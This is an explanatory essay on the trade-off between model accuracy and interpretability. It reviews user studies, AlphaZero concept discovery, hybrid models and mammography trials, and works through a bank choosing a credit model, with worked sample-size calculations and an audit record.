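If visible weights can distract people, an interpretable model may not be the easiest one to understand. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property. The models predicted whether a student would fail or whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one opaque model, a random forest with or without SHAP scores. For each model, participants predicted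 its output for one student or house and named the input that mattered most to the model overall.

Neither task showed a significant difference between the interpretable models and the opaque ones. People who saw the decision tree did worst on the second task. In the schools study, 65 of the 83 people who saw the tree named the right input, compared with 87 of the 91 who saw the opaque model with SHAP scores. Those who named the wrong input often picked the one at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, although they had been told in the instructions which inputs mattered most.

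This is weaker evidence for opaque models than it first seems. Bell and colleagues gave everyone a list of the model's most important inputs, so even the bare opaque model came with a global explanation. Each person answered each question only once per model, which left 160 answers per group in each study, so the studies could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. The question about the most important input also confused some participants, who thought it referred to the particular student or house. The result supports the narrower claim that people can often predict what a model will do without being able to follow how it works, but an auditor who has to check the calculation still needs to follow it.

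### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking users whether an explanation helped is much cheaper than testing whether it did, but their answers can be badly misleading. On the logic questions, 63% of people who saw the arguments tailored to the AI's confidence rated its help as useful, against 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. Bansal and colleagues found no detectable difference in accuracy between the two groups. A company that relied on the ratings would have paid experts to write explanations that did not measurably improve users' accuracy.

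People's reports can also differ from their behaviour. In the first experiment on flats, people rated their confidence a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale for the simple, visible model than for the hidden eight-input one, yet they followed both equally closely. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found no difference in confidence either.

Readers can judge whether an explanation seems clear, but they can't tell whether it has misled them about the model, because a false idea can seem just as clear as a true one. Their complaints may deserve more attention than their praise. In the study by Bell and colleagues, people in the schools group who said they were confused were generally much worse at predicting the model's output. The exception was the opaque model without SHAP scores, whose output they predicted well despite their confusion. Both groups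 also rated the interpretable models as more confusing than the opaque ones.

### When a model has learned something that people haven't

All these tests used concepts that the participants already knew, such as bathrooms or school grades. A model that performs better than any person may rely on patterns that nobody has named, and people would then have to learn a new concept to understand the explanation.

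Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its network for concepts that human players lack. They looked for patterns of activity that were stronger along the line of moves AlphaZero preferred than along the lines it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped another AI system learn to play such positions and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then made puzzles from positions that showed the pattern strongly, with AlphaZero's move as the answer, so nobody had to put the concept into words.

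Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2,700, first solved puzzles for three or four concepts each. Next they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
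| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24, and each of them improved. However, no comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, so practice or an easier second set could explain some of the gain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they changed "show" to "suggest" when describing the improvement. The scoring was strict, though. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as wrong.

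It is harder to say what the grandmasters understood. One called part of AlphaZero's plan "not natural" but could explain what several of the moves achieved. Before the lesson, another found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about gaining space, but afterwards missed the move in a different puzzle on the same concept. Even the researchers could describe the concepts only loosely, for example as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. A player may learn to recognise such positions without being able to state a principle. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine article, also reports that it is difficult to evaluate how fully the grandmasters understood the concepts.

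The method may not work outside chess. According to Newsroom America, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be unsatisfied with a method they couldn't fully explain to their peers. Programs from the physicist Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen have designed experiments that no physicist had found. Laboratories have already built many of these experiments, so a design can be useful before anyone understands it. Krenn expects that computers will "probably" soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. Krenn calls this prospect the "dystopia of future science" and considers such solutions unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But Krenn hopes that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break the solutions into pieces that people can manage.

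The bank would have a similar problem if its foundation model relied on a combination of inputs that no credit expert recognised. Twenty well-chosen examples might teach loan officers to spot the pattern, but a refused applicant would still need a reason in words.

### A test the bank can run before deployment

The bank can test its refusal letter in about a week. Suppose it has two versions, both of which describe the model accurately. One gives the debt ratio that would have led to approval, and the other gives the amount of debt, in euros, that the applicant would need to pay off.

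1. The bank writes down the question, the smallest improvement that matters and the method of analysis before anyone takes part.
2. It recruits people who resemble its applicants and have never worked in lending, and assigns each of them one version at random.
3. Each person reads the letter and the record of the applicant who owes €4,000 on a €10,000 limit. They then choose the smallest repayment that would have led to approval: €1,000, €1,500, €2,000 or €3,000.
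4. The bank reruns the model on all four changed records to confirm that the answer is €2,000.
5. It compares the share of right answers for each version. It can ask for ratings and comments afterwards, but they don't decide the result.

The number of people needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of right answers. The 1.96 is for a 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If a small pilot suggests that 60% understand the ratio, the numbers are:

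| Share who understand the euro version | People needed per version |
|---|---|
| 75% | 149 |
| 70% | 353 |
| 65% | 1,467 |

About 300 people are therefore enough to detect an improvement of 15 percentage points. With that improvement, a quarter of readers would still misunderstand the better letter, so the bank should also set a minimum share of correct answers.

Loan officers need a different test, because the main danger is that they accept bad recommendations. Few banks can test 300 officers, but a bank can compare each officer's decisions with and without explanations. Each officer decides on two sets of 20 past applications, seeing the model's recommendation and confidence for both sets but its explanations for only one. Half the officers see explanations for the first set, and the other half for the second. If the difference between an officer's two scores has a standard deviation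 of 20 percentage points, the bank needs 2.8² × (20/10)², or about 32 officers, to detect an average difference of 10 points.

The bank should include perhaps eight wrong recommendations in each set of 20 and score them separately. Scores based on eight files vary more than scores based on all 20. If their standard deviation is 30 points, a test with the same 32 officers can detect only differences of about 15 points or more in how often they accept bad advice. So many errors may also make officers more suspicious than they would be at work, and the test would then underestimate over-reliance.

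## Choosing an algorithm that meets both requirements

The bank can now identify the *feasible set*, which contains the candidate models that meet both requirements. For each of these models, the whole confidence interval for accuracy lies above the target, and the explanations pass the tests that the bank agreed on before it saw any results. If several models qualify, the bank can choose between them on other grounds, such as price. If none does, it has to change something.

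### Three models and three targets

Suppose the bank has a scorecard with an AUC of 0.76, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with 0.785 and a tabular foundation model with 0.80. These figures are invented, and the example uses AUC instead of the cost of errors to keep the arithmetic short.

The bank is considering two explanation requirements. Under the strict one, each refusal letter must state exactly how much every input added to the applicant's score, using the amounts from the model's actual calculation. The scorecard and the EBM can meet this requirement because their scores are sums. The foundation model can't, because its Shapley values are not part of the calculation that produced the score. Under the looser requirement, the letter must name a tested change that would have led to approval, as the bank's earlier refusal letter does. All three models can meet this one.

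| AUC target | Accurate enough | Feasible with exact reasons | Feasible with a tested change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | All three | Scorecard, EBM | All three |
| 0.78 | EBM, foundation model | EBM | EBM, foundation model |
| 0.795 | Foundation model | None | Foundation model |

If a manager raised the target from 0.78 to 0.795 only because the best model could reach it, no model that can give exact reasons would meet the target.

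The comparisons in the table don't account for sampling error. With 5,000 test loans, 500 of which ended in default, the 95% margin of error on each AUC is about 0.025 by a standard approximation. Allowing for that margin, the EBM and the foundation model would meet the target of 0.75, the scorecard would not, and none of the models would meet 0.78. The bank would need about 120,000 test loans to confirm that an AUC of 0.785 is above 0.78. A smaller lender may have to accept a lower confidence level, which it should choose before the test.

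With a target of 0.78 and the looser requirement, two models remain, the EBM and the foundation model. In the bank's earlier comparison, the foundation model saved 20 units per 1,000 applicants relative to the EBM, where a unit is the cost of refusing one good customer. If that cost is €200, the foundation model saves €4,000 per 1,000 applicants, before the supplier's fees and the extra audits. For a bank with a few thousand applicants a year, the EBM is probably the better choice.

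### Improving the simple model

Suppose the bank needs both an AUC of 0.795 and exact reasons. It could look for better inputs, such as a record of the applicant's income over the past two years. This costs money, and applicants have to hand over more personal data. The new inputs must also mean something to the people who read the letters. *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the guidance on choosing a model from the UK regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a lender that uses GPS locations and has to record what the location is supposed to indicate about the applicant.

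An opaque model can help find useful combinations of inputs. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a tabular foundation model on each dataset and used an attribution method to find which groups of two or three inputs the model relied on together. They then added the most frequent groups to an EBM as extra terms. This method could detect that a currency mismatch matters only for long loans, an effect that pair terms miss.

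They tested the method on 79 tables and ranked nine ways of choosing the terms. For predicting amounts, their method had an average rank of 3.5, compared with 4.6 for the EBM's usual search. In a separate comparison of six models, the EBM with four of these terms averaged 2.3, ahead of the boosted-tree program XGBoost at 3.3 but behind the foundation model at 1.6. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, and none of the tables had more than 2,000 rows, so the bank would have to measure the gain on its own loans.

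According to the ICO, some banks and insurers already use opaque "challenger" models this way while keeping interpretable models for decisions about customers. The ICO asks these firms to document the practice and justify any complicated input that comes from a challenger.

The bank could also use *distillation*, which means training an EBM to copy the foundation model's forecasts and then using the EBM to make the decisions. Unlike a surrogate model, a distilled model replaces the original, so its calculation is the exact explanation. Distillation can work better than training on actual outcomes because a forecast of 43% carries more information than a record that a borrower defaulted, and the foundation model can label any number of made-up applicants.

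But an EBM can copy only the patterns that its curves and pairs can represent. A decision tree can represent any pattern if it is large enough, but at that size it is no longer readable. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods for turning a tree ensemble into one tree with matching performance often produce far more leaves than a reader would want. The bank should treat any copy as a new candidate and test it on real outcomes, since close agreement with the original doesn't prove that the copy meets the target.

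The bank might also narrow the task by using the EBM only for existing customers, whose records are longer, and leaving new customers to loan officers. This takes staff time, and the AUC may fall despite the better records, because a group of similar people is harder to rank than a mixed one.

### Passing the hard cases on

A *hybrid model* lets an interpretable model decide the cases it handles well and passes the others to an opaque model or a person. Heile and colleagues built one from small decision trees. Each leaf of a tree either gives an answer or passes the case on to the next tree, and the last tree can pass it to XGBoost. Training minimises

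errors + η × cases passed to XGBoost + τ × number of questions

where η and τ are penalties that the developers choose. Suppose 100 similar applicants reach a leaf, and the tree would be wrong about 12 of them and XGBoost about 9. Passing them on avoids 3 errors and costs 100η. If η is 0.02, the cost is 2 and the tree passes them on. If η is 0.05, the cost is 5 and the tree decides for itself.

Heile and colleagues compared the accuracy of this hybrid, when it passed at most 25% of cases to XGBoost, with one tree for everyone and XGBoost for everyone:

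| Dataset | One tree | Hybrid | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home loans | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| California housing | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Bicycle hire | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Rl, a benchmark dataset | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

On the home loans, the differences were within the margin of error, so a lender with similar data would gain little from the hybrid. On the housing and bicycle data, the hybrid recovered nearly all the accuracy that the single tree lost. To come within 2 percentage points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets in the study, the hybrid had to hand off about 40% of cases.

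In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) put a short list of rules in front of an opaque model. On two datasets from American population surveys, the rules could decide about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, a hybrid with three rules was more accurate than the opaque model alone, probably because the rules kept it from learning noise.

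Neither method guarantees that the simple model is good enough for the cases it handles. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) adds such a guarantee. Before either model runs, a small logistic regression estimates whether the simple model's error would be within a set tolerance of the opaque model's. The developers use cases with known outcomes to choose the cut-off for sending a case to the simple model. If 300 of these cases would go to the simple model and none exceeds the tolerance, the developers can be 90% confident that fewer than 0.8% of future cases sent to it will.

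Meeting the guarantee can mean using the simple model for few cases. At one fairly strict tolerance, which up to 20% of the simple model's cases were allowed to exceed, the method gave that model only 24% of cases. The guarantee also assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, and a recession could make that assumption false for a lender. Most of the datasets recorded how well neural networks performed with different settings, so they provide little evidence about decisions on people.

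A hybrid would not give the bank exact reasons for every refusal, because it passes the difficult cases to the foundation model, and these are likely to include many refusals. The bank might try to avoid this by using the foundation model only to overturn the EBM's refusals. Every refused applicant would then have an exact list of the reasons for the EBM's decision, but the letter could not explain why the foundation model had not overturned it.

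If the hard cases go to a loan officer instead, every applicant can get reasons from whoever made the decision. The bank then has to pay the officers and measure their accuracy on those cases, where they may be less accurate than the EBM. The officers' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones.

### Giving up part of a requirement

The bank could accept the looser explanation and spend more on testing. It would send applicants the tested change, keep the quarterly audit, and rerun the model on altered records to look for discrimination. This keeps the AUC of 0.80, but nobody could read through the model to find a false lesson like the one about asthma and pneumonia, and the tests would catch only the problems someone thought to test for.

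The bank could also lower the accuracy target to 0.78 and use the EBM. This would lead to more bad loans and lost customers, and the bank can estimate their cost in euros. Lowering the target won't help if that cost is more than its business plan allows.

The last option is not to deploy a new model. This has a drawback too, because the current system or the loan officers will keep making mistakes. The ICO suggests first measuring the performance and interpretability of the existing technology as a baseline. A new model that misses its target may still be better than what the bank uses now. In that case, the bank should check how the target was set.

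### Reading mammograms

Suppose a hospital wants software to help read mammograms, the x-rays that screening programmes use to find breast cancer. The software must find at least as many cancers as one radiologist, with no more false alarms. Because the inputs are pixels, every algorithm that could come close to this target is an opaque neural network. If the hospital also required exact reasons for the software's outputs, no algorithm would meet both requirements.

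The hospital should therefore ask what each person needs to know. A radiologist needs to know which part of the image looks suspicious, so the system can mark that part for the radiologist to check. The hospital's managers need to know how often the system is wrong and for which patients, which a good trial can show.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested a network on past mammograms from two German screening sites that had supplied none of its training data. The network found 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women. A single radiologist found 87.2% and cleared 93.4%, so the network alone does not meet the hospital's target.

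They then simulated a hybrid in which the network classified the cases where its confidence was high and a radiologist read the rest. The hybrid found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women. The network would have correctly cleared about 63% of all examinations without a radiologist. On these figures, the combination meets a target that the network alone misses.

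This was a simulation on old cases, funded by Vara, the company where several of the researchers worked. It also counted only cancers that the screening programme had found at the time, so a system could do well on this test and still miss the cancers that radiologists miss.

A randomised trial in Sweden provides better evidence. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing. According to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The AI system's score determined whether a second radiologist also read it, and the system marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

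The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with the standard two readers, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). An expert panel's review, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that this 12% difference was not statistically significant, though the trial showed that screening with AI was no worse. Screening with AI also found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

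A hospital could reasonably use this system without knowing how the network recognises a tumour. The trial supports the arrangement it tested, in which a radiologist read every image, but it doesn't show that the network could safely clear women on its own, as in the German simulation.

### A general assistant

The bank's staff also want a general-purpose chatbot that can draft letters, answer questions and work with documents. Every candidate is a large language model, so no interpretable model is available at any level of accuracy. The bank also can't set one accuracy target, because nobody can list everything that staff might ask.

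It can apply the procedure to one use at a time instead. The figures in this table are invented:

| Use | Accuracy target | Explanation requirement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine letters | Staff accept 80% of drafts with minor edits | None, because staff read every letter | Allow if it passes |
| Answering questions about lending rules | 97% of 500 test answers are correct | Each answer cites a clause that supports it | Allow if it passes |
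| Calculating repayments | No errors | Every step is open to checking | Use an ordinary program |
| Approving or refusing loans | AUC of 0.78 | Exact reasons | Use the EBM |

For the last two uses, the assistant can still pass the figures to the repayment program or the EBM and report the result, as long as it can't change that result. This makes it less convenient than a general assistant, and staff may ask it for an opinion on a loan anyway. The bank therefore needs to log how people use it and block or review uses that have not passed a test. Each new use, and each new version of the model, goes through the same steps.

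### Which requirement should yield?

*Opting for the technical solution*, part of the guidelines from the European research project PANELFIT, recommends the more interpretable algorithm when there is no trade-off with performance. When there is a trade-off, it suggests that accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explanation more in policing, while recruitment needs both equally. This advice helps only if the organisation has decided how small a difference in performance counts as a tie. The foundation model's advantage over the EBM was just within the margin of error, so one manager could treat the two models as tied while another counted the difference as a saving.

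The ICO's advice depends on the type of data an application uses. For social or demographic data, which can reflect discrimination, it advises organisations to prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes. It is more willing to accept complex models for biological or physical data. It says an organisation should use a black box only if it has considered the risks, has the staff and resources to run the system responsibly, and can add explanation tools good enough for the setting.

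The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a general demand for explainable models in medicine is a mistake. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed, based on a theory of how cancer spreads, that this would prevent its return. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was wrong. London concludes that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better guide than explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model for its simplicity can lead to deaths.

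London applies this to the pneumonia model too. The model's forecast for patients with asthma was correct under normal care, but using it to decide who could go without that care would have been a mistake. London proposes approving each system only for the task it was tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for a particular disease.

London's standard is demanding, and most models never meet it. Drugs have to pass trials on patients, while developers usually test a model on old records. The asthma pattern would have passed a test on old records, and researchers found it because they could read a model. The Swedish trial meets London's standard. To meet it, a lender would have to approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and few lenders would want to do this on a large scale.

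*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that this gives designers a reason to build one. An accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. But the preference may be a mistake, since people who can see how a model works don't always use it better.

A middle position is that an imperfect explanation is better than none. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI systems. They can, but the experiments on text-based tasks and tasks resembling loan decisions found no reliable improvement, so a hospital should test the explanations with its own staff before relying on them.

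Rudin objects to using opaque models for high-stakes decisions because a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong for some cases, and the person affected can't tell which. Rudin also denies that opaque models are usually more accurate on tables of meaningful data, whereas London's argument matters only when they are. Much of their disagreement therefore depends on accuracy, which an organisation can measure for itself. Rudin also helped build the hybrid trees, which pass cases to a black box when simple models fall short.

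When a model that is harder to explain really is more accurate, the best reason to choose it is that people can check the outcomes. Doctors learn within a few years which women had cancer, and a trial can compare two ways of screening. A refused borrower has no such protection and may need the reasons for the refusal to find an error in the record. This favours the accurate network for mammograms and the EBM for loans, unless the bank's accuracy gap is much larger than in the example.

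### The record to keep

An auditor who sees only the chosen model can't tell whether the bank considered a simpler one, or whether it set the target after seeing the scores. The ICO tells organisations to record how they chose a black box. Its checklist also covers which data they used for training and testing, how each update changed the model's outputs, and who is responsible for validating the explanations. A bank that chooses an interpretable model should keep the same record, since someone may ask why it gave up accuracy.

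A larger lender that tested the three models on 150,000 loans might write:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Requirements | AUC above 0.78 with 95% confidence; exact reasons for every refusal. The credit committee set both on 3 March, before training began |
| Data | Training on loans from 2019 to 2023; testing on loans from 2024, which nobody used for tuning |
| Scorecard | AUC 0.755 to 0.765. Rejected for accuracy |
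| EBM | AUC 0.781 to 0.789. Reasons matched the calculation in all 500 test letters; 81% of 300 readers understood them, against a minimum of 75%. Chosen |
| Foundation model | AUC 0.796 to 0.804. Rejected because it can't give exact reasons |
| Estimated cost of the choice | €4,000 per 1,000 applicants, compared with the foundation model |
| Objections | The head of lending wanted the looser explanation requirement |
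| Responsible person | The head of model validation |
| Reasons to reopen the choice | The default rate rises by half, the law changes, or a new interpretable model gains 0.005 in AUC |

The lender should store the test data, the code and every version of the model with this record, for as long as privacy law allows. An auditor could then rerun the tests and check whether the rejected models failed.
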